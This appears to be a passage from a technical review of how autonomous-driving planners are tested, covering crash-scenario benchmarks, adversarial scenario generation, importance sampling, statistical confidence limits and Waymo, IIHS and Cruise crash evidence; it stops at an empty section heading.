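NeuroNCAP lets the planner keep driving as the danger develops. Its developers modelled it on Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests for new cars, and *NeuroNCAP* (2024) is the paper that introduced it. The simulator rebuilds nuScenes scenes and adds a vehicle that is stopped in the lane, coming head-on or crossing from the side. As *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) explains, the score rewards a planner for avoiding the crash or for hitting the other vehicle more slowly. A run without a collision earns 5 points. Otherwise the score is

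4 × max(0, 1 − v / v₀)

where v is the impact speed and v₀ is what it would have been if the car had done nothing. A planner that halves the impact speed gets 2 points.

UniAD collided in 89% of the runs and VAD, a similar planner, in 93%. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), two newer planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, collided in only 28.0% and 37.5% of runs. Extra training on computer-generated dangerous scenes, chosen to target each planner's weaknesses, cut these rates to 12.2% and 19.2%.

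Training on dangerous scenes might improve a planner's results only because the scenes resemble the test. The paper also reports results for both planners after training on simple scripted scenes that match two of NeuroNCAP's three crash types. This helped less, with collision rates of 17.9% and 34.3%, so resemblance to the test doesn't explain the whole gain. But all the results come from three types of staged crash, and a planner that brakes at every unusual vehicle would also do well on them. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader set, with 300 scenarios of eight types.

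### Collisions that nobody could avoid

A planner shouldn't lose points for a crash that no driver could have prevented, but few benchmarks identify such crashes. The clearest example is HUGSIM, which adds vehicles to 81% of its 436 scenarios and, in a quarter of all scenarios, steers one of them into the planner's car. *LaWanle* replayed the human driver's recorded path in all 436 scenarios. The path scored 0.88 in the scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in those with them.

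The replay's 0.15 is a poor measure of how well a person would do, since the recorded driver never saw the added vehicles and the replay can't brake for them. It also doesn't show that the crashes were unavoidable. If HUGSIM's total is a plain average over scenarios, the replay would score about 0.29 overall, below UniAD's 0.33 and far below WA-JEPA's 0.46, but this isn't evidence that these planners drive better than people. A fair comparison would need people to drive the same scenarios live, which the LaWanle team plans to arrange for its turns.

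It is also unclear how much of a HUGSIM score reflects good reactions to the added traffic. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a version of DrivoR without camera input on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes. It scored 32.2 out of 100, compared with 36.4 for the normal version. The paper attributes the small difference to limited interaction with other road users in these scenes. Another possible reason is that the normal DrivoR can see the other vehicles but rarely reacts to them, which would match its result on ExceptionDrive.

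Partial credit for slowing down, as in NeuroNCAP, makes unavoidable crashes less of a problem. Another solution, which NavSafe-∞ partly adopts, is to find at least one planner that can handle the situation. NavSafe-∞ is separate from NAVSIM's navsafe split and has 280 scenarios based on real driving logs, covering 28 kinds of event. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car follows the recording for two seconds, then the planner drives until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Other vehicles react only partly to the car.

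*LaWanle* reports that the best of 20 learned planners succeeds in 62% of the cases and a rule-based planner in 81%. At least four-fifths of the cases are therefore possible to pass, so impossible cases can't explain all of the learned planners' failures. The other fifth could be very hard, impossible or just beyond that particular planner. Part of the 19-point gap may come from differences in the planners' inputs. Rule-based planners usually receive the true positions of other road users, and if this one did, it had a large advantage over planners that had to work from camera images.

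ReCogDrive, which barely reacted to inserted pedestrians, also does poorly here. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a success rate of 29.4% for a version trained only to imitate human drivers. A method for picking the most promising of its candidate plans raised this to 31.1%, or about five more scenarios out of 280.

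## Adversarial search and the estimation of failure rates

NeuroNCAP and similar tests give every planner the same staged crash scenarios. An adversarial search instead keeps changing a scenario until one planner fails. This is a quick way to find faults, but it doesn't show how often the planner would crash on the road, because the search can create situations that hardly ever occur there. To estimate a crash rate, testers also need to know how likely each simulated failure is in real traffic.

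### How a search finds a crash

A basic search has five steps:

1. Take a scenario and decide what may change, such as another car's speed or the moment it changes lanes.
2. Simulate the scenario with the planner driving.
3. Measure how close the planner came to a collision, for example by the smallest gap to another vehicle.
4. Adjust the scenario to make that gap smaller.
5. Repeat until the planner crashes or time runs out.

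The third step makes the search efficient. Suppose another car cuts in 20 m ahead and the gap never falls below 6 m. If a cut-in at 15 m reduces the smallest gap to 3 m, the search can try 11 m next. A search that recorded only whether a crash happened would have no information for choosing the next distance until it produced a crash by chance.

An unconstrained adversarial search produces useless crashes, because the easiest way to hit the planner's car is to drive straight at it. The search must therefore be limited to scenarios in which the other road users behave plausibly and the planner could avoid the collision.

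### STRIVE

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a method that enforces both conditions. STRIVE takes eight-second clips from nuScenes recordings, keeps the first two seconds and changes how the other vehicles move in the remaining six.

STRIVE doesn't edit the vehicles' paths directly. Rempe and colleagues first trained a traffic model on recorded driving. The model represents each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers and turns that list into a path that obeys the basic physics of a car. The search changes the numbers to minimise a sum of four terms:

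L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

- L_adv is small when another vehicle comes close to the planner's car.
- L_prior penalises movements that are unlikely under the traffic model.
- L_init penalises departures from the original recording.
- L_coll penalises the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road.

The first term also selects the attacker:

L_adv = Σ δᵢₜ dᵢₜ²

Here dᵢₜ is the distance between vehicle i and the planner's car at time t. The weights δᵢₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the distance is smallest. With only two candidates, at distances of 2 m and 5 m, the nearer gets about 95% of the weight. The search therefore concentrates on whichever vehicle is already closest to a collision, and nobody has to choose an attacker in advance.

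The planner is a black box, so the search cannot calculate how a small change in traffic would alter its driving. STRIVE therefore keeps an imitation of the planner inside the traffic model and repeatedly corrects it to match the real planner's behavior. Generating a scenario with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

A second search then checks whether the crash was avoidable. It holds the attacker to its path and looks for a path that would have kept the planner's car out of the collision. If it finds none, STRIVE discards the scenario.

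Rempe and colleagues tested a rule-based planner that, like PDM-Closed, cannot change lanes. It crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and the second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of the new crashes. They also compared STRIVE with a simpler search without a traffic model, testing both on a car that replayed its recorded path. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated or braked about half as hard on average (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²), and more of the crashes were avoidable (83.5% against 73.4%).

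However, STRIVE's plausibility check is weakest for the attacker, the vehicle whose behaviour matters most. The traffic model's training data contained no crashes, so a strict penalty for unusual movement made collisions hard to produce. STRIVE therefore relaxes the penalty for the vehicle closest to the planner's car.

The crashes were still useful for finding faults. After tuning on ordinary scenarios alone, the planner crashed in 68.6% of a held-out set of generated scenarios. Tuning on both kinds cut this to 51.4%, but crashes in ordinary scenarios rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Using a separate group of settings for dangerous moments avoided that increase and still reduced crashes in the generated scenarios to 54.3%. In most of the head-on and rear-end scenarios, the planner crashed with every setting because it couldn't leave its lane, a limitation that tuning couldn't fix.

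In *Realistic Extreme Behavior Generation for Improved AV Testing*, Dyro, Foutter and colleagues (2024) enforce plausibility differently, by slightly altering a model that predicts how people drive until it predicts a path that ends in a collision. The alterations must stay below a set size and avoid the directions that would most quickly worsen the model's fit to normal driving. This makes plausibility measurable, but the tester still chooses the size limit.

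### SafeBench

STRIVE produces whatever crashes the recorded scenes allow. *SafeBench* starts from crash types instead. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *SafeBench*, chose eight situations based on NHTSA's pre-crash typology and built them in CARLA:

- an obstacle on a straight road
- an obstacle during a turn
- a lane change
- passing another vehicle
- another vehicle running a red light
- an unprotected left turn
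- a right turn
- negotiating a crossing

Each situation has ten routes, and four methods generate the dangerous details. Two methods attack the planner by changing the starting positions or paths of other road users. The other two also use explicit rules or constraints, because purely adversarial traffic sometimes breaks traffic rules or physical laws. The result is 2,352 test scenarios.

Xu and colleagues found that some scenarios transfer between planners better than others. A set generated against one planner can therefore be biased against that planner, as Test14-hard is against PDM-Closed. A fair comparison requires running the search separately against each planner with the same computing budget, or against a planner outside the comparison.

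SafeBench's overall score is a weighted sum of ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness. Unlike in nuPlan's score, good results on other measures can offset some crashes, so the collision rate is more informative than the total.

### Scenarios from formal specifications

A search normally needs a new formula with hand-tuned weights for each kind of crash. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the formula with precise statements about who does what and when. A language model drafts the statements from a plain description, and a program checks them for errors before the search starts.

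In one specification, the vehicle ahead must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second, starting between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and the braking must cause a crash if the car behind does nothing. The method creates this attack first, then works out a response for the car behind. The steps are separate and in this order because a safety rule for the car behind could otherwise move the attacker out of the way. When Zeng and colleagues let each rule move both vehicles, the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%.

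They also use a stricter test of avoidability than STRIVE's, whose escape path can start before a driver could have noticed anything. Their test requires the threatened car to keep its original motion until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible. They also tried only braking in the lane from that moment. This avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main experiment and never required more than 2.0 m/s², which is gentle. A planner that crashes in one of these scenarios has therefore made a clear mistake.

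The method covers fewer crash types at each stage:

| Stage | NHTSA types | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user is involved, so the method is applicable | 23 of 37 | 71.3% |
| Public datasets contain the necessary road users and maps | 16 | 57.8% |
| The method produced at least one valid scenario | 11 | 46.9% |

A crash type counts toward the 46.9% figure if the method produced a single valid scenario of that type, however many forms the type takes on the road, so the figure is not the share of crashes the method can reproduce. Success rates also vary widely. Across the full sets of cases, the method produced a valid scenario in 56% to 80% of attempts for a braking vehicle ahead. For turns across another car's path, it succeeded in 13% of attempts on nuScenes and at most 2% on the other platform, CommonRoad.

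Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenarios than on the unedited scenes. Zeng and colleagues then made the braking scenarios harder by requiring the vehicle ahead to stop and by setting a minimum for how hard the car behind would have to brake. On the same 64 nuScenes scenes, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 8% to 11%. Flow Planner's result depends on how hard the testers made the scenarios, so neither 13% nor 42% is its failure rate on the road.

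### From failures to crash risk

To get from test failures to a crash rate, testers need to know how often the car meets each situation. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write the probability of a crash as a sum over scenarios, in which each scenario's probability is multiplied by the probability of a crash in it. Per mile of driving, and with a term for what the list leaves out, this becomes

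R = Σ eᵢ pᵢ + u

Here eᵢ is the exposure, or how many times per mile the car meets situation i, and pᵢ is the probability that the planner crashes when it does. The remainder u is the risk from situations nobody listed. The situations must not overlap, or the sum will count some crashes twice.

The invented figures below show how much exposure matters.

| Situation | Encounters per million miles | Crashes per encounter | Crashes per billion miles |
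|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| A pedestrian steps out | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| A car comes the wrong way | 0.01 | 1 in 2 | 5 |

An adversarial search would quickly find the wrong-way car, since the planner crashes in half of those encounters. But eliminating these crashes would remove only 4% of the listed total, while halving the failures with cut-ins would remove 40%. Counting deaths instead would give the wrong-way crashes more weight, because head-on crashes are usually more severe.

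Common situations may matter more than the emphasis on the long tail suggests. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Rare cases still matter, because today's common failures are the easiest for developers to find and fix.

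*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) avoids estimating exposure, or how often each scenario occurs, by measuring what share of all possible scenarios is dangerous for a planner. It argues that this measure gives approximately the same result as crash rates when comparing highly automated vehicles. But this seems to hold only if the planners' remaining failures are about equally common on the road. If one planner fails with close cut-ins and another with wrong-way cars, the share of scenarios in which each fails does not show which planner is safer.

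The planner also affects how often it encounters dangerous situations. As Liu and colleagues point out, one that avoids lingering in other drivers' blind spots will meet fewer dangerous cut-ins. Halving the number of these cut-ins halves the risk from them, even if the planner doesn't react to them any better. A test that begins with the cut-in cannot measure this improvement.

The remainder u is the hardest part to estimate, because testing the listed situations more thoroughly doesn't reduce it. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 86 papers on finding critical scenarios, describe the number of possible scenarios as virtually infinite and coverage as an open problem. Letting traffic develop freely in a simulator can reveal some situations nobody thought to list, but only those the simulator can produce.

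### Importance sampling

The most direct way to estimate a crash probability is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. For a failure probability p and n independent trials, the relative error is about

√((1 − p) / (np))

If p is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million trials. Most of them would be uneventful.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of drive x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate of the failure probability is

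p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), with w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

F is 1 if the planner crashes and 0 otherwise. The weight w is small for a drive that is much more common in the simulation than in reality.

Suppose a reckless cut-in happens in 2 out of every million drives, and the planner crashes in half of those cases. Its failure probability from this cut-in is one in a million. A tester instead makes the cut-in happen in 20% of simulated drives, so one trial in ten ends in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.000002 / 0.2, or 0.00001. In 900 trials, the tester can expect 90 crashes, and the estimate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million.

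The number of crashes in 900 trials would typically differ from the expected 90 by about 9, or 10%. The tester therefore gets the same precision as with 100 million ordinary trials. This is an ideal case because every crash has the same weight. When weights differ greatly, a few crashes can dominate the estimate, and the tester needs many more trials.

The method can also give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose the planner has another fault, unrelated to cut-ins, that causes a crash in one drive in a million. The planner's true failure probability is then two in a million. The altered simulation doesn't make the second kind of crash more common, so 900 trials have less than a 0.1% chance of including one. The tester will almost certainly report one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%.

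Importance sampling is still statistically unbiased, since the average over endless repetitions would be correct. The rare run that included the second fault would give an estimate hundreds of times too high, which would balance all the runs that were too low. But someone who runs the test once will probably get an estimate that is too low. This helps explain why Xu and colleagues warn that classical importance sampling may consistently underestimate the risk of complex systems.

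### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights depend on P(x), the probability of each drive in real traffic, which testers must estimate from a traffic model. If the reckless cut-in really happens in 10 drives per million instead of 2, every weight in the example is five times too small, and so is the estimated crash rate. Running more trials reduces the random error in the estimate but does not correct this bias.

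Small errors can also compound, because the weight of a drive is a product of ratios, one for each action that the simulation made more or less likely. If the traffic model underestimates the probability of each of ten successive actions by 10%, the weight is about 35% of what it should be.

To get these probabilities right, Liu and colleagues first fit a model of ordinary driving to recorded traffic. Because the recordings contain very few crashes, they then add human error by making each simulated driver sometimes fail to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjust how often different errors occur until the mix of simulated crashes resembles the mix in real crash records.

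Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that their simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data. The close match is only modest evidence that the model is right, because the team had adjusted the simulation to match crash statistics. Different combinations of errors could produce the same crash rate but endanger an automated car in different ways. People may also behave differently around an automated car than around each other.

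The team then raised the frequency of dangerous actions and tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the Mcity test site. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports that such an estimate takes about 3,500 simulated drives and 936 hours on several cloud servers.

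A gap that large is unlikely to come from errors in the traffic model alone. But the result doesn't show that the method works for a car that is about as safe as a human driver. At one crash every 332 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough for a relative error of 10%. At the human rate, 100 crashes would take about 33 million miles. Importance sampling is most needed when crashes are that rare, but a small error in the probability of a rare action would also matter most then.

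The freely developing traffic revealed faults the team had not anticipated. For example, Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. That finding is useful even if the estimated crash rate is wrong.

### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling works well only if the altered traffic is dangerous in the right ways. Choosing the alterations by hand is impractical when dozens of vehicles interact for minutes. Sun and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the surrounding cars, rewarding them only when the tested car crashed. The surrounding cars learned to drive more aggressively, but such training is difficult when crashes are very rare.

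Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain the difficulty mathematically. A neural network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. If only a fraction ρ of the examples contain useful information about safety, the rest contribute nothing but noise. Let σ₁² be the variance of a correction calculated from all examples, and σ₂² its variance when the calculation keeps only the useful ones and counts the rest as zero. Then, if the size of the corrections is unrelated to whether an example is useful,

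σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ

If only one example in a million is useful, the variance is at least a million times larger than it needs to be. Adding data helps slowly because nearly all of it is uninformative. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity and regard it as a root cause of the long-tail problem. The useful examples should include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also needs to learn what prevented a crash.

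In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues remove the uneventful moments from the training data and join up the critical ones, so that almost every example helps train the surrounding traffic when to attack. They report that the resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than tests in ordinary traffic. They also tested a real car on a track, using augmented reality to supply the dangerous traffic.

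Importance sampling is harder to use on longer drives with more vehicles because, as Liu and Feng note, its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The 2026 study limits this by altering only one vehicle at a time while the others drive normally. At each moment, the software multiplies the probability of each action a vehicle could take by the estimated chance that the action would cause a crash, adds up the results for each vehicle, and picks the vehicle with the highest total. Because the estimated chance of a crash comes from a model of human driving, the method may direct too little testing at situations that are difficult only for an automated car.

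*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first tests of two methods of searching for failures on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found failures where random sampling found none. The study then looked for patterns in the sensor noise that led to the failures, so that engineers could fix shared causes rather than individual failures.

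Other researchers are trying to make simulated crashes more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. It represents a crash in four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, reacting, and colliding. Using real crashes addresses the weakness in STRIVE's traffic model, which learned only from driving without crashes.

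*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies learned sampling to a much simpler example, in which a car must brake behind another and the true failure probability is 0.845%. The method first learns which starting conditions lead to failure and then samples mostly from those. In tests, taking ten times as many samples reduced the error of importance sampling almost tenfold, while ordinary sampling needed about a hundred times as many for the same improvement. But in another example, with a small drone, the learned region left out some of the failures. The main weakness of learned sampling is that a search concentrated on known danger zones can miss others, as in the example with two faults.

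### What a clean result rules out

Many tests in this field are so small that a planner can pass all of them by luck. If it passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure probability still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 36 | 8.0% |
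| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A planner that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten out of ten trials about 5% of the time, so a perfect result on one interPlan category of ten scenarios is compatible with failing a quarter of similar cases. For larger tests, the highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Even a perfect result on all 80 interPlan scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of 3.7%.

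A limit of 3.7% per encounter can correspond to a high crash rate. If all 80 trials were close cut-ins and a car met one of these every 1,000 miles, as in the invented table above, the planner could crash once every 27,000 miles, about 12 times the human crash rate in the Michigan data. The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real cut-ins, but a search does not select scenarios at random.

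Liu and colleagues try to learn more from a small number of tests. Besides estimating a crash rate, they gave Autoware a kind of driving test with 14 skills, and it passed 6. For instance, it had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases, each run three times. They assume that a planner that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and they place more test cases where the risk is higher. With this assumption, they choose enough cases to reach what they call 95% confidence.

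That confidence is justified only if the assumption holds. In *LaWanle*'s tests, rotating the car by a few degrees was sometimes enough to make a planner fail a turn it had passed. If a planner's failures are scattered like this, passing one case provides much less evidence about nearby cases. The simple formula doesn't need this assumption, and for 36 cases without a failure it allows a failure rate of up to 8%.

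Pass-or-fail results also hide large differences. Autoware failed both the unprotected left turn and the test with pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk because of collisions, but it collided in 2.6% of runs in the first and 79% in the second. These percentages are far more useful for estimating crash risk than the number of skills passed, though they would still need to be weighted by how often a vehicle encounters each situation.

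In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The figure is roughly 3 divided by the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

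Driving 275 million miles without a death would require either luck or a car much safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of doing so, and one with half their fatality rate would have a 22% chance. After a single death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to show with the same confidence that its fatality rate is below that of human drivers. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

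Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. At the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, a million miles without a crash would support the equivalent claim about crashes of all kinds. But a car can have few minor crashes and still be unusually prone to deadly ones, so evidence about all crashes cannot replace evidence about deaths. Mileage counts apply only to the software that drove the miles. If developers replace the planner halfway through, they must start again or show that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

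## Evidence from deployed vehicles and the rules for approving them

Robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers directly, without a simulator or a traffic model. This comparison includes common and rare situations in the proportions the cars encountered them. But it is only possible after years of driving on the road, so regulators have to approve the cars on other evidence.

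### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's safety data hub reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The crash data come from reports that operators must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark to match the districts where its cars drive, because crash rates are higher in dense districts. Crashes count regardless of who caused them, and severity is based on the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

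| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from the crash counts behind these rates, about 183, 80 and 3, and treat the benchmark as exact. Waymo's rate for serious crashes rests on only three events, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so chance can't explain the difference.

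Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths, so the company publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes. Even with no deaths, its total would fall just short of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed. The result for serious injuries is encouraging, but it combines deaths with injuries that people survive, and the two could fall by different amounts.

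Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type. The table shows the six types with the most crashes in the benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
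| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the benchmark. In most of them, another driver probably ran into the back of the Waymo car. NAVSIM's scores exclude such collisions unless the tested car is at fault, so they provide little information about the type of injury crash that is now most common for Waymo cars.

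### Objections to the comparison

The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo says the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The closest substitute comes from insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which Waymo conducted with the insurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars, which have better safety equipment. The second comparison accounts for the age of the cars, but not for whether their drivers were drunk, tired or distracted.

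Waymo also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and it raises its any-injury benchmark to account for them. If it does this by dividing the police-reported figure by 0.68, the reduction without the adjustment would still be 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two comparisons may slightly understate the difference.

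Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more severe driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, someone was hurt in 44% of those in which the robotaxi had a passenger, 14% of those in which it was empty, and 28% overall. If Waymo's injury rate rose in proportion, from 28 to 44, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, still 72% below the benchmark. The airbag figures are also evidence that empty vehicles don't explain the whole difference, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

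The comparison also has limits that adjustment cannot remove. Waymo cannot correct for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark contains no freeway driving and hardly any snow, so the results don't apply to either. The results also combine miles from many software releases. Each release drives slightly differently, so miles from older releases are only indirect evidence about a new one.

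### An independent check

Waymo's method comes from its own peer-reviewed studies, the latest covering 56.7 million miles, so an outside check is valuable. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read the operators' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. Only 22% of the crashes met or might have met this standard.

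Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Allowing only for chance, 64 crashes are consistent with a reduction of about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often. The 40% reduction is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking unpredictably, although they might still cause some that way.

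IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The results for single cities agree less well. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's hub shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Waymo's adjustment for dense districts may also raise its benchmark there. The overall reduction is much better established than its size in any one city.

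The analysis in this check is independent, but the mileage and the crash reports both come from the operators. Jang found that the written accounts often leave out facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. For example, 46% of the crashes in which a report named a police agency looked unreportable because the written account didn't mention the police. If IIHS missed as many reportable Waymo crashes as it found, the rate would double to 2.56 per million miles, which is still 37% below the human rate.

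### Other operators

No other company publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. The study found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but these counts include supervised driving and can't be turned into crash rates.

Jang compares the proportions of different crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The study uses reports from all operators and a sample of police-reported crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one car turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. A language model classified the crashes from their written accounts, and its errors could more easily explain the result for turning crashes than the result for single-vehicle crashes.

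In fairly severe crashes, robotaxis hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit a robotaxi from behind. Without Waymo, the dominant operator, the figure is 14, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 45. The second figure is the best available hint that the pattern isn't unique to Waymo. It doesn't show how often the other companies' cars crash, because a fleet with five times the human crash rate could have the same mix of crashes.

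Jang also found that the federal data can be misleading when taken at face value. In the full set of crashes, operators reported 791 in which only the robotaxi needed towing and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Robotaxis are more often the stationary car that gets hit, so damage alone should have produced the opposite pattern. Companies probably tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

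### What crash rates leave out

Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the difficult situations that people meet in a lifetime of driving. This is a good argument for situations that come up often, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but a much weaker one for the rarest situations. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times in Waymo's total mileage. If the cars had failed and injured someone every time, those failures would account for only about 27 of the 183 injury crashes, and the overall reduction would still look excellent.

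Crash rates also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. Three of the four incidents below show problems that a low crash rate can hide, and the fourth shows how much a test's result depends on when the test starts.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

A human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the impact for a side collision, so it pulled the car over to the kerb, dragging her about 6 m. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

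Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. In its recall report to NHTSA, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a search of 6.4 million miles of recordings, the size of Waymo's case study, would probably not have found one.

Staged collisions with pedestrians are common, so some tests include the first half of the event, but hardly any cover the second half, when the serious failure occurred. nuPlan and NAVSIM give a zero for an at-fault collision with a pedestrian, so driving on afterwards can't lower the score. CARLA's driving score is even higher if the car completes its route after hitting someone. STRIVE would discard the case if no path could have avoided the first impact. An object-level planner couldn't make the same mistake in any of these tests, because it would receive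 the pedestrian's true position under the car.

### Waymo and school buses, 2025

In autumn 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped in Atlanta to let children off. The school district in Austin reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December to update their software, but the Austin district recorded further violations after the update.

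None of these school bus cases appear in the injury figures because nobody was hurt. School buses stop every school day, so the situations weren't rare. They were hard because the rule requires drivers to stop for flashing lights and an extended sign even when the road ahead is clear.

The standard scores would have missed this. NAVSIM's extended score checks for red traffic lights but has no term for school buses, and an object-level planner receives the bus only as a box. A useful test would need a planner that can see the bus's lights, a scene in which they are flashing, and a scoring rule based on local law. Waymo's human-rated dataset comes closest, because the raters deduct points for illegal driving. But under a literal reading of their rubric, a plan to drive past the bus could get 8 out of 10.

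### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

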